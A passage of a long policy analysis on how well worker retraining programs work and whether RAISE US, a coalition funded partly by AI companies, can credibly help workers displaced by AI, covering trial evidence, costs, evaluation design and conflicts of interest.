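Roodman and Massenkoff nevertheless estimate that programs roughly break even, because they count benefits over a whole working life. According to The Stochastic Parrot, they estimate that programs consisting mainly of training raise lifetime earnings by $14,146, slightly more than the $13,000 cost. The earnings figure is discounted, meaning that money that arrives later counts for less.

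Participants and the government share the gain. The government recovers more than half of what it spends, because it collects more in taxes and pays less in benefits. If it recovers $7,000, for example, it is still $6,000 out of pocket, while participants are about $7,000 better off. A program like that doesn't save the government money, but it may be worth doing because it moves money to people with low incomes at almost no net cost to society.

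The estimate depends heavily on how long the gains last. At a discount rate of 3 percent, an extra $1,000 a year would have to continue for about 19 years to be worth $14,000 today. Most trials follow people for only a few years. If the extra earnings stopped after five years, they would total about $5,000, well under half the cost. "Roughly break even" is a fair central guess, but much of the gain it counts is projected beyond the years the trials covered.

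### What federal programs have achieved

Worry about automation led to the first large federal training program. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962, and 1.9 million people took part over the next decade. Men typically trained as machinists, mechanics and welders, and women for clerical work, according to Jacobs. Computers later took over many clerical tasks, so some of that training prepared people for jobs that were also vulnerable to automation.

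Its successors have had a weak record in trials. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 paid for local programs for disadvantaged workers, and researchers ran a randomized trial of it from 1987 to 1992. The official results showed modest earnings gains for adults, especially women, and none for young people. Jacobs is a little too harsh in writing that participants saw no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings and that any gains were generally short-lived.

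Congress replaced the JTPA in 1998 with the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the law that came before WIOA. A national trial compared three levels of help. One group could use only basic services such as job listings, a second could also see a counselor one-on-one, and a third could get training as well. Counseling raised employment and earnings, but adding the offer of training produced no further gain in the first 30 months. Jacobs has good reason to call the evidence inconclusive, since trainees spent part of the 30 months in class, when they could work less, and people in the other groups could find training elsewhere.

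The results for Trade Adjustment Assistance are more relevant to job losses from AI, because the program served experienced workers who had lost their jobs to an outside shock. Researchers compared participants with similar laid-off workers who weren't in the program. Participants were less likely to have a job in the first couple of years, probably because many were in training. Four years after the layoff, they still worked less and earned slightly less than the comparison group.

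But matching can mislead here too, if the people who turned to the program had the worst prospects. Benjamin Hyman, who co-wrote the study of wage insurance, used a comparison closer to a lottery. Federal investigators, some more lenient than others, decided which groups of workers qualified. Workers who qualified because they happened to get a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. The two studies disagree, and I put more weight on Hyman's method.

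Equitable Growth (2026) draws on lessons from trade assistance to recommend that workers displaced by AI get help quickly, without complex approval processes. Roodman and Massenkoff think a similar program is worth considering for people who can show they lost their jobs to AI, because income support gives them time to recover before the job loss leads to something worse.

The current system does little to move people into work less exposed to automation. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analyzed about 23 million periods of WIOA participation, mostly from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5 percent of participants got any training, since most came for help with their job search. Among people with adequate records, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation.

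Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's outcome from -1 to 1, based half on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involved less routine work. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. Older participants did worse, and apprentices did best. The study can't show that age or apprenticeship caused these differences, because it has no control group and employers choose their apprentices. The scores also leave out people who had no job afterward, so overall results are probably worse. A less routine job isn't necessarily safer from AI, which can do a good deal of non-routine office work.

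Federal training is also cheap compared with the programs in the trials. About 200,000 people a year get training vouchers at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. The average program in the Anthropic review cost five times as much per person. People with vouchers also have to choose among more than 75,000 programs without data that would let them compare results.

### How sector programs work

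Sector programs design their training with employers in one high-demand industry and place graduates in jobs there. They usually screen applicants, teach technical skills and workplace habits, and help with problems, such as transportation, that might make people drop out.

**Year Up** takes low-income people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school and trains them for jobs in information technology and finance. They spend about six months in class and then six months in a full-time internship, often at a large company. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that also funds RAISE US, reports that participants typically received $150 a week during training and $220 during the internship, along with mentoring, college credit and help finding a job. The program cost about $28,290 per person, and employers paid $16,700 of that for their interns, which gave them a good reason to care about what the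 course taught.

The main Year Up trial covered 2,544 people at eight urban sites, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026). People offered a place earned several thousand dollars a year more than the comparison group, and the gains lasted for years. *Why is Sector-focused Training the Most Effective Reskilling Policy Initiative?*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, puts the return at about 2.5 times the cost.

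Community groups in San Antonio, Texas, founded Project QUEST in the early 1990s after a Levi Strauss factory closed. It helps low-income adults get through community college, mostly in health care fields such as nursing, by paying for tuition and books, providing extra help with math and reading, and holding regular meetings with a counselor. In a trial of about 400 people, participants earned less than the comparison group at first because they were studying. Nine years after the trial began, they were earning roughly $5,000 a year more.

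**Per Scholas**, which began in the Bronx, offers free courses of about 15 weeks that prepare people for computer support jobs and a recognized industry certificate. It tests applicants' reading and math and interviews them before offering a place. It was one of four providers in WorkAdvance, a trial that added career coaching after people started work. The other providers trained people for environmental cleanup in New York, transportation and manufacturing in Tulsa, and health care and manufacturing in Ohio. By the second year Per Scholas had raised earnings by about a quarter, while the cleanup program had little or no effect. All four followed the same basic model, so the results seem to depend heavily on the provider and the industry.

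J-PAL (2022), a research center at MIT, reviewed four randomized evaluations covering nine sectoral training programs and found large gains in employment and earnings. Most of the benefit came from getting people into better-paid, higher-quality jobs rather than simply getting them back to work sooner, according to MIT News' *How sectoral employment training can advance economic mobility*. RIETI says companies hesitate to pay for skills an employee could take to a competitor, so outside programs can provide training that employers might not.

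The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that rates education research, credits Project QUEST and Year Up with only one or two positive effects each. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* argues that some of the clearinghouse's rules are arbitrary in these cases and that the clearinghouse left out newer reports with better long-term results. Brookings has the stronger case on earnings, because the longer follow-ups show whether the gains last.

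### Screening and the trouble with copies

Per Scholas and the other WorkAdvance providers accepted about one in five applicants, according to The Stochastic Parrot. The trials held their lottery after this screening, so both groups had passed the same tests and screening doesn't explain the difference in their results. But it does limit whom the results apply to, because nobody knows how much the rejected applicants would have gained. A program that had to accept everyone might also lose the trust of the employers who hire its graduates.

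Successful programs can be hard to copy. In the 1980s, trials found large gains at the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, which taught basic math and reading as part of job training and worked closely with local employers. The Labor Department then paid for copies elsewhere. MDRC, the research organization that tested them on young people, found no overall gain in employment or earnings after four and a half years, even at the sites that followed the original most closely.

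According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff's explanation is that a provider can need years to build relationships with employers and learn to track a region's needs. A new site can copy the timetable and textbooks in a few months, but earning employers' confidence in its graduates takes longer. The original may also have benefited from Silicon Valley's strong job market.

Even a faithful copy of a tested program may not work everywhere. *What Works at Scale?* found that most recent trials of workforce programs were small, used unrepresentative samples and took place in the largest cities. A town with one hospital has jobs for only a limited number of nursing assistants. AEI's *Expanding economic opportunities through evidence-based sector training* recommends stable funding, following the original model closely and allowing enough time to show results. It also says that serving thousands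 more people will require changes such as shorter courses. Shortening a course conflicts with following the model closely, because the trial tested the longer version.

Roodman and Massenkoff recommend testing a rapid expansion, like the "fire drill" Anthropic has offered to fund. That would be more useful than another small trial of a program that already works at its present size.

### Can people from AI-exposed jobs retrain?

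The most direct evidence comes from *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of training under WIOA and its predecessor from 2012 to 2023. The researchers matched each trainee with a similar person who entered the program in the same year, came from an occupation with similar AI exposure and got only job-search help. They then compared how the two people's earnings changed from the three quarters before the program to the three quarters after it.

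Trainees from occupations with above-median AI exposure gained about $1,470 a quarter compared with the people they were matched with. This was about 25 percent less than the roughly $1,960 gained by trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained only about $1,040. So people from exposed jobs can benefit from training, but they seem to benefit more if they train for work that AI is less able to do.

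A gain of $1,470 a quarter is almost $5,900 a year, about six times the average in the randomized trials. The true effect is probably much smaller. People who choose training may be more ambitious than those who only want job-search help, and caseworkers may steer the most promising clients toward courses. The study also measures the effect on people who trained, while the trials include those who turned down the offer. Three quarters is too short to show whether the gains fade.

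The sample is also smaller than the headline figure. Local boards had recorded the necessary occupation codes for only 22 percent of the training periods, and after other exclusions the researchers could match 108,215 periods. People with missing codes looked similar to the rest, which makes it less likely that the gaps skewed the results. The comparison between groups of trainees is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because the same kinds of bias affect every group, though perhaps not equally.

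"AI exposure" is also broader here than the risk from today's chatbots. The main measure dates from 2017, and most of the trainees finished before ChatGPT existed. In the earlier years, the measure mainly reflects ordinary computerization of routine office work.

The most important result for a future wave of layoffs is that the gains came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps more when companies have to consider people they would normally pass over. If that is right, retraining would work worst when the most people needed it. The question is still open, though, because an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations found some evidence that programs like these do better in weak job markets.

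### The case against relying on retraining

Julian Jacobs has made the fullest recent case for skepticism about retraining. Jacobs points to the weak record of federal programs and argues that there may be too few good jobs to move into, that many people can't afford to retrain or don't want to, and that nobody knows which skills employers will need. A later paper by Jacobs and Canedy lists Google DeepMind as one of Jacobs's employers.

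Technology can reduce the number of skilled, middle-wage jobs for years, even if total employment recovers. Training might then only change who gets the remaining ones. A normal trial can't detect this because it doesn't measure the loss to people outside the study who would otherwise have got the graduates' jobs. Bruno Crépon and colleagues looked for such losses in France by varying the share of young job seekers in each area who got help finding work. They found that some of the gains came at the expense of others, especially where jobs were scarce.

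The best reply to the concern that retrained workers displace others is that some good jobs stay empty for lack of qualified people. When Project QUEST helps someone become a nurse in a city that is short of nurses, the new nurse doesn't push another one out, and their old job opens up for someone else. This works only while there are shortages to fill. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) warns about AI as a general substitute for labor, and that warning covers retraining as well as wage insurance. Even if AI's effects are milder, the vacancies may be for poor jobs. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of participants in federal programs go into low-wage support roles such as nursing assistant.

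Retraining pays off less for older workers because they have fewer working years left to recover lost wages. A worker who gives up $40,000 in pay to study for a year, and then earns $4,000 a year more, needs ten years to make up the loss. That is a good investment at 27 but not at 60. A witness made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, and added that retraining outside apprenticeships tends to have uneven results because there may be no vacancy at the end. Roodman and Massenkoff warn that experienced professionals might need years of retraining to get back to their old income, and sector programs aren't designed for them.

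Results are somewhat better for people who have time to study. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) found that unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college earned less than similar people for two years, but about 6 percent more after three to four years. In Washington State, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that a year of community college raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 10 percent, mostly through technical, math and science courses. Neither study was randomized, but both support Raimondo's point that people need an income while they train.

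Wage insurance may help people close to retirement more than retraining would. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* reports that most of displaced workers' losses come from lower pay in their next job rather than from time out of work.

Training organizers often struggle to predict what employers will need, and Jacobs notes that workers seem to move from one automation-prone occupation to another. AI makes prediction harder because it is improving quickly. Even the best programs, such as Year Up and Per Scholas, built their records on entry-level jobs in computer support and finance, mostly before ChatGPT. AI can now do many of the tasks those beginners used to perform, so a trial from 2014 can't show that the same course would work in 2027.

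Sector programs at least learn early about falling demand for a job, since they talk to employers constantly and notice when their graduates stop getting hired. Short courses also limit the damage of training for the wrong job, because a person loses 15 weeks instead of two years. The New York Fed results favor teaching broader skills and training people for occupations less exposed to AI, though a provider would have to keep checking which occupations those are.

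Thorbecke, in *What if AI retraining is just a comforting lie?*, worries that promises of retraining make job losses easier to accept politically while the people who lose their jobs get little. The trial results justify that worry if retraining is the only help offered. Jacobs thinks governments should keep retraining as one part of a broader response. Jacobs also thinks they should run new experiments on workers who have lost their jobs to technology, because few existing studies focus on them.

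## How far could $1 billion go, and how would success be measured?

If RAISE US raised its full $1 billion and spent all of it on ordinary training courses, it could offer places to about 77,000 people, and roughly 1,500 to 2,300 more people would have jobs as a result. RAISE US instead wants to find out which policies work and then persuade governments and companies to spend their own, much larger budgets on them. That could help far more people, but only if several things go right. By early December 2026, RAISE US did not appear to have published an evaluation plan or any results from its pilots.

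### What the money would buy

The evidence review that Anthropic published puts the average cost of training at about $13,000 per person offered a place, so $1 billion would pay for about 77,000 places. If two or three more people are in work for every hundred offered a place, each extra person in work would cost between $430,000 and $650,000.

That price makes training look worse than it is, because it leaves out people who would have found a job anyway but get a better one after the course. Across all trainees, earnings would rise by about $77 million a year. The government would also recover more than half of the $1 billion through higher taxes and lower benefits. But RAISE US would get none of that money, so it couldn't use it to train a second group.

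The best sector programs would do much better. The table combines the costs Arnold Ventures reports for Year Up with the gains of $5,000 to $10,000 a year that Work Shift reports for a few of the best programs.

| | Average program | Year Up, RAISE US pays everything | Year Up, employers pay for interns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to RAISE US per place | $13,000 | $28,290 | $11,590 |
| Places for $1 billion | 77,000 | 35,000 | 86,000 |
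| Extra earnings per year | $77 million | $180–350 million | $430–860 million |
| Places as a share of 11 million workers | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The figures in the last column would be hard to achieve. Employers would have to pay about $1.4 billion for 86,000 interns when many of them are hiring fewer beginners, and Year Up would have to grow enormously without losing quality. Still, the comparison suggests that a firm promise of several thousand paid internships from RAISE US's large employers could be more useful than their donations, because it would make each training dollar go more than twice as far.

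McKinsey estimates that the 11 million workers in the table may need to change occupations. Offering each of them a training place at average cost would take $143 billion, and the $735 million promised by late October would pay for only about 57,000 places. All of these sums are illustrations, since RAISE US will also spend money on policies such as wage insurance.

### Compared with federal spending

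The U.S. Department of Labor estimated that its main account for job training and employment services would commit about $3.97 billion in fiscal year 2025. RAISE US's entire $1 billion would fund that account for about three months. RAISE US plans to spend $125 million to $167 million a year, equal to 3 to 4 percent of the account's estimated 2025 total.

The administration planned to spend less in fiscal 2026, about $3.69 billion, while a Senate bill proposed $3.98 billion. Congress settled the budget in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* puts the fiscal 2026 total for all three areas at $226.1 billion, almost the same as in 2024.

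Much of the training account pays for services other than courses, such as job-search help. Training vouchers cost only about $500 million a year, and RAISE US plans to spend a quarter to a third of that. Its spending would therefore be tiny compared with the whole workforce system but fairly large compared with the part that sends adults to courses.

### Changing how others spend their money

The Rockefeller Foundation's launch release puts annual US spending on colleges, job training and unemployment benefits at hundreds of billions of dollars. If the total were $200 billion, moving 1 percent to better programs would redirect $2 billion every year, twice the one-time sum RAISE US hopes to raise. Corporate budgets are large too, with Amazon alone promising another $1 billion for its own employees' education. A fund of RAISE US's size can therefore probably do more by producing evidence than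 by paying for courses.

Raimondo told Allen that the coalition would "figure out what works and scale it nationally." For that to happen:

1. A pilot has to improve people's jobs or pay.
2. Researchers have to measure the improvement well enough to be sure of it.
3. Other states or companies have to adopt the policy.
4. The policy has to work for them too.

Suppose half of the pilots work, researchers detect 80 percent of the successes, other states adopt 30 percent of those, and half of the copies work. Under these invented figures, only 6 percent of pilots would lead to a policy that works elsewhere. With 20 independent pilots, however, the chance of at least one such success would be about 70 percent.

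One successful improvement to federal training vouchers could raise pay more than spending the whole $1 billion on average courses, which would add $77 million a year. About 200,000 people get the vouchers each year, so raising each person's later pay by an extra $1,000 a year would add $200 million a year for each year's group of trainees. The improved vouchers would probably cost more than today's, though.

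The 30 percent adoption rate has some basis in research. The People Lab, a Harvard research group, found that city departments adopted only about 30 percent of the behavioral interventions they had tested in field experiments. Its researchers think organizational inertia may explain this. These departments ran the tests themselves, so a governor who only reads about another state's pilot may be even less likely to act. A pilot that improves an existing program, such as Maryland's service year, should be easier to continue than one that needs a new office and budget.

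Government officials are more likely to adopt reforms when the evidence is local or local researchers recommend them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is a good reason to run pilots in states, but it also means a result from Maryland may not persuade officials in Texas. RAISE US may therefore have to repeat a successful pilot in several places. This would be slow and expensive, but it would show whether the policy works outside the state that designed it.

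### When the Labor Department copied a successful program

The federal government tried something similar in the 1990s, when it paid for copies of San Jose's Center for Employment Training (CET) at 12 sites. Only four sites copied it closely, according to MDRC's *The Challenge of Repeating Success in a Changing World*, and all four were older programs that CET itself ran. Several sites struggled to keep operating, and staff had trouble reproducing CET's way of finding jobs for trainees.

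Even the four faithful copies didn't lead to more jobs or higher pay, apart from some early gains for young women that the U.S. Department of Labor noted in its summary. MDRC found that young people offered a place at these sites got 218 more hours of training in the first year than the comparison group and were more likely to earn a certificate. The gap in training narrowed as people in the comparison group found courses of their own.

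If the department had counted only training hours and certificates, it could have declared the copies a success. It learned that they weren't because it paid for a randomized trial of the copies instead of relying only on trials of the original. RAISE US should also run randomized trials of the copies of any policy it spreads.

Youth Today (2007) reported that two of CET's founding principles, serving the most disadvantaged people and working closely with local employers, had made the program harder to copy. AEI recommends writing down what successful programs do so that others can follow it. This should help with teaching and screening, but less with winning employers' trust.

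WorkAdvance, the trial that included Per Scholas, is a more encouraging case. Its designers drew heavily on an earlier study of sector programs. Participants' earnings rose by an average of 14 percent, or nearly $2,000, according to MDRC's *New Findings Show That WorkAdvance Sectoral Training and Advancement Program Boosts Earnings* (2016). That gain is about twice the average for training programs but well below that of the best ones, and results varied greatly among the four providers.

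Brookings cites research by Lawrence Katz and colleagues finding that sector programs succeed because they train people for well-paid industries, teach skills that other employers recognize, and help people past barriers that keep them out of those jobs. A program that copies their timetable but trains people for low-paid work leaves out the most important of these features.

Some of the policies RAISE US wants to test should be much easier to copy than a training program. Wage insurance is mostly a payment formula, which another state could reproduce exactly, and a tax credit is similar. The effects could still vary with the local job market, but neither policy would depend on a gifted director or 20 years of contacts with employers. RAISE US therefore has good reason to put a substantial share of its research money into such policies, even though training is more popular.

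### Paying for results

RAISE US wants states to reward job outcomes instead of enrollment. The simplest way is to pay a college for each graduate who finds work, but this can give more money to the college that helped fewer people. Suppose a suburban college and a rural college each train 100 people. In the suburb, 72 find jobs, but 70 would have found them without the course. In the rural area, 50 find jobs, and 40 would have found them without the course. At $5,000 per job, the state pays the suburban college $360,000 and the rural one $250,000, although the rural course helped 10 more people find work and the suburban course only 2.

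A state can try to fix this by paying more for people who are harder to place. Britain did so in its Work Programme, which began in 2011 and paid providers mainly for getting long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported in 2014 that its results were about the same as those of earlier programs. Providers were planning to spend less than half as much on the hardest-to-help people as they had originally intended. The higher payments evidently weren't enough to make helping them worth the expense.

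Paying only for jobs beyond what a comparison group achieves would be fairer but slower. A small college's results would also vary a lot by chance, so a state could use this method only for large providers or for many small ones together. RAISE US hasn't explained how it would set the payments. Testing two or three formulas against each other would be one of the more useful things it could do, because states could apply the best one to money they already spend.

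### What a fair test would need

**A comparison group.** Brown's matching method would give RAISE US one, though a lottery would be more reliable.

A trial also needs large groups to detect a small effect. If about 70 percent of people would find work without the training, a trial needs roughly 5,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 percentage points. At $13,000 a place, the training alone would cost nearly $70 million, about half of what RAISE US plans to spend in a year. Detecting a gain of ten points would take only about 330 people in each group, and the training would cost a little over $4 million. RAISE US can therefore afford many trials of policies that might have large effects, but very few of ordinary courses.

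Earnings need to be tracked for several years, because people often earn less while they study and the early gains from a weak program can fade. In its launch release, RAISE US promises to measure employment, earnings and advancement, and whether workers "land and keep good jobs", but it doesn't define a good job or how long someone has to keep it. Brown's researchers will be able to use federal tax records to follow people for years fairly cheaply.

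If a six-month course starts in mid-2027 and researchers follow its participants for three years afterward, the results won't arrive before 2031. RAISE US planned to spend its first $500 million within three to four years of its launch, so it will have to make many of its decisions on early results.

A program could help 23-year-olds and do nothing for 55-year-olds, and an average would hide the difference. RAISE US wants to help both groups, so it should report their results separately, along with results for people from occupations with high AI exposure. Researchers need to name these groups in advance, because if they check 20 groups afterward, they will probably find one that seems to have benefited even if the program had no effect.

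In its launch release, RAISE US promises to study what works and promote "proven solutions", but it doesn't promise to publish its failures. If it publishes only its successes, states can't tell policies that work from those that succeeded by chance. But governors and companies that lend their names to a pilot won't like reports that it failed, and RAISE US has to keep raising money.

Arnold Ventures, one of RAISE US's funders, already follows a stricter practice. Its *Summaries of RCT Grants* links each funded study to an analysis plan the researchers wrote beforehand. The researchers post the plan publicly and record any important changes, so readers can see whether they later switched to a more flattering outcome. Several newer studies will test whether programs with promising early results still help people years later, according to Arnold Ventures' *Building Evidence for Better Policy*.

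### What RAISE US has published so far

RAISE US has co-written a labor market study and announced a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association, but neither tests a program. It doesn't appear to have released a list of its grants and their amounts. The lack of results isn't surprising after five months, since a pilot that started in the fall could hardly have useful ones yet. However, researchers should write an evaluation plan before the first person enrolls.

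A new lab at Brown's Watson School will study many of the programs that receive money from the university's $50 million pledge for workforce development in Rhode Island. One of them, Building Futures, received $1.5 million and is already working with Friedman to build data collection into its program. That money comes from Brown, not RAISE US, but the same researchers could help RAISE US build data collection into its pilots from the start.

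Some early claims about RAISE US have been too strong. In July, Governor Moore said the partnership with the governors' association would give states "real-time data on the most effective strategies". Such data can show how many people enrolled, finished a course or found a job, but not how many of them would have found one anyway or what they will earn in three years. States that copy a policy in 2027 based on such numbers should treat it as another pilot, with their own comparison group.

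## Can a group funded by AI companies serve workers' interests?

RAISE US can serve workers well where their interests match its funders', for example in finding out which courses lead to good jobs. It is harder to trust where those interests conflict, such as on whether AI companies should pay higher taxes or introduce their products more slowly. There is no public evidence that a funder has changed any of the group's decisions. But RAISE US's main safeguard, a Policy Lab that takes no corporate money, doesn't stop companies from influencing what the lab gets to study.

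### The conflict of interest

AI developers make money when other businesses adopt AI, and some of those businesses will use it to employ fewer people. The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job* calls RAISE US "largely bankrolled" by the companies causing the disruption. Outsiders can't confirm that "largely" is accurate, since RAISE US doesn't disclose gifts. But Raimondo told Masters of Scale that a lot of the money had come from companies, and named Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

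Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public when RAISE US launched, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Investors pay less for a company if they expect governments to tax it heavily or restrict its products. Public anger about lost jobs makes both more likely, so the two companies have a financial reason to show that somebody is dealing with the problem.

Retraining costs AI companies very little compared with the alternatives. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion on AI in 2026, according to The Decoder. The $1 billion that RAISE US hopes to raise over several years equals about 12 hours of that spending. A 1 percent tax on the same spending would raise more than seven times as much in one year.

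Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed putting half the stock of the top AI companies into a publicly owned fund, which would cost them much more. Half of OpenAI alone was worth about $250 billion in October 2025. A hypothetical gift of $100 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a law by 0.04 percentage points.

Funding from AI companies could bias what RAISE US chooses to study even if no funder pressures Raimondo. The group still has up to $265 million to raise, and its staff can guess which topics might put donors off. It could run honest studies of wage insurance, short-time compensation and training, but never study a tax on layoffs. If unemployment then rose, Congress would have good evidence on policies funded by taxpayers but none on policies funded by AI companies. This bias is hard to detect because every study RAISE US published could be accurate.

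### Who objects, and where organized labor stands

Most of the criticism of RAISE US's funding has come from journalists. No union leader appears to have attacked it publicly. Jane Oates, the former Labor Department official, objected that it neglected existing state programs. Critics in universities, think tanks and Congress have mostly argued for different policies instead of criticizing RAISE US by name.

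In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) argues that American workers used to have two defenses against new technology. Unions gave them a say in how employers used it, and a safety net supported them while they retrained and looked for other work. Both have weakened since the mid-20th century. RAISE US is trying to repair part of the safety net, but its terms don't require employers to consult workers before introducing AI.

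Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, supports RAISE US. In her statement in the Rockefeller Foundation's launch release, she said that working people should be included in every decision about their jobs, and that AI puts everyone at risk when employers force it on workers without their "input and consent". She called RAISE US a better way forward because it brings labor together with business, politicians and researchers. She didn't present retraining as the answer or comment on the funding. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the AFL-CIO has its own technology institute, which emphasizes protections for workers as AI develops.

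Raimondo told Allen in October that the breadth of the coalition, including organized labor, was one of the "secret ingredients" of its strategy. But labor's formal role is small. Shuler sits on the advisory board, where she and Ai-jen Poo were two of 23 members at launch. (The Philadelphia Inquirer mistakenly puts her on the RAISE US board.) Advisers can argue, or embarrass RAISE US by resigning, but they don't control its budget.

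A right to refuse pilot programs would give workers more influence than two advisory seats. General Motors, UPS and AT&T fund RAISE US and have large unionized workforces. RAISE US could start by requiring the union's agreement for any pilot at those companies.

### Can the Policy Lab be independent?

RAISE US promised in its launch release that corporate contributions would not fund the lab's work, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that philanthropies pay for it. This protection is worth having because a researcher paid by a foundation has less reason to worry about publishing a result that Amazon dislikes.

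However, the lab's budget would depend on corporate donors even if foundations paid for all of it, because the lab belongs to an organization that relies on corporate money. Suppose RAISE US has $100 million from companies and $50 million from foundations, and the lab costs $30 million. RAISE US could pay for the lab entirely with foundation money and spend the other $120 million on state pilots and other work. If the companies left, RAISE US would have $50 million for a $150 million program, and the lab would have to compete with the pilots for funding.

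The pilots that are supposed to test the lab's ideas in practice are a bigger problem, because the companies in the employer coalition help design them and may host them. The funding rule covers the lab's own work, but RAISE US hasn't said whether it also covers the pilots the lab studies.

For example, a company might offer to test redeployment in a department with plenty of vacancies nearby, while leaving out a call center it was about to close. Most participants would get new jobs, and the lab, working independently, would report this accurately. A governor who read the results might conclude that redeployment works, without knowing that the company had excluded the call center.

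RAISE US could reduce this influence by letting the lab choose the sites and the measures of success. Its contracts with companies could also guarantee that the lab can publish without their approval and get data on the departments they left out. RAISE US doesn't appear to have published any such terms.

### The board of directors, and what companies know

None of the directors RAISE US named in June is an AI company executive, and Allen's report on the October funders doesn't mention any new directors. This keeps the anchor partners from voting on the budget or the choice of chief executive, but a large donor can still influence those decisions if it can decline to give again.

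Having many funders probably helps protect RAISE US from pressure by any single company, since it could survive losing one of them. It does less to protect against interests the companies share. Walmart, General Motors and Microsoft are in very different businesses, but all three would probably dislike a tax on layoffs.

One practical reason RAISE US gives for involving companies is that those deploying AI have the "most direct line of sight" into where jobs are changing. These companies do know first. A company that plans to automate its billing department next spring knows months before the layoffs show up in any statistics. But it also has a good reason to keep quiet, because its best billing staff might leave early.

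The argument supports consulting companies more than taking their money, since a government can require the same information by law. In the economic policy framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026) calls for rules requiring AI labs, itself included, and other firms to report how they deploy AI and how this affects their workforces.

Raimondo told Nawaz and Merchant that a planned transition is in every company's interest. That is plausible, but companies that agree the country needs a plan may still want someone else to pay for it.

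Harry Holzer, a professor of public policy, sits on the Google-funded commission that Raimondo co-chairs. He told the New York Times that the commission's members wouldn't hesitate to talk about resources, and suggested "an excess-profits way of dealing with that" if AI companies start making enormous sums. His promise was only about the commission, but because Google now funds RAISE US too, the commission's recommendations will still help show how far people will go in proposing costs for the companies that fund their work.

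Raimondo's endorsement of Senator Mark Kelly's bill is the best evidence that she is willing to oppose her funders, though it would be stronger evidence if her statement had mentioned the bill's tax on technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that RAISE US was exploring corporate tax changes when it launched, but these could just as easily lower its funders' taxes as raise them.

### What the AI companies say they would support

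Anthropic's framework goes well beyond anything RAISE US has announced. It matches policies to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for keeping and redeploying workers, grants for sector programs, better job matching |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, payments for people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job, help for the industries hit hardest, rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement |
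| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching; possibly new taxes, a basic income or public funds that own stakes in AI companies |

In the framework, Anthropic accepts the critics' main point about retraining. It warns that if AI can do most of the work people now do, even a good mix of retraining and help with finding or changing jobs may not keep everyone employed. Governments would then have to consider how fast companies introduce AI. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic supports RAISE US only to avoid discussing more drastic policies.

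But the timing suits Anthropic. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in November, when Sperling (2026) gave the figure in *On AI*. Since the Second World War, the monthly rate has reached 10 percent only in the early 1980s, in 2009 and in 2020. Anthropic would therefore support limits on displacement only in conditions about as bad as the worst postwar downturns, when many of the layoffs would already have happened. It argues that the limits must apply to every company because any that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. That is a sound argument for a law, but it also gives Anthropic a reason not to slow down until Congress passes one.

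The unemployment rate is also an awkward trigger because most of the damage so far has come from slow hiring. Anthropic recognizes that pay and job quality can get worse while unemployment stays low. It also recommends watching wages, underemployment, the number of people in the labor force and workers' share of national income, but sets no thresholds for them.

Anthropic is vaguer about who should pay. Its possible revenue sources include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and charges on AI use. It says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but also that it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for the worst scenario. Among the proposals for today's economy, the investment accounts could cost AI companies the most, because governments might fund them partly with AI company shares. The framework doesn't specify how many shares, or whether the companies would give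 them away or sell them.

The OpenAI Foundation's plans to study public wealth funds and higher taxes on capital point in a similar direction but are less detailed.

When executives at Microsoft and Amazon explained their companies' support for RAISE US, they talked about skills and jobs but did not mention taxes or slower deployment. Andy Jassy of Amazon said that AI would reshape how nearly every job works. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the New York Times that cross-training lets a company move people "from jobs that are being eliminated to jobs that are being created". This works only if companies create enough new jobs, which Anthropic thinks may not happen.

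### What the critics would do instead

David Autor, the MIT economist who advises RAISE US, has made a strong case for doing more than sending people to look for work. In his launch statement he said the country had learned from the China shock that "get a new job" is "not a viable policy", and he called it a surrender that still hurts Americans. The China shock was the surge of Chinese imports, mainly in the 2000s, that closed many American factories. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment in the hardest-hit areas stayed low for more than a decade, partly because few people moved away to find work. Goods became cheaper across the country, but the people who had lost their jobs received little of the benefit.

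Autor supports RAISE US because he thinks policies and institutions decide whether a change like this creates opportunities or does lasting harm. But the China shock also supports the argument for more than training. Laid-off furniture workers in towns with no openings needed new employers more than they needed courses. AI may not ruin particular towns in the same way, since nearly every city has office jobs, but there would also be fewer unaffected places to move to.

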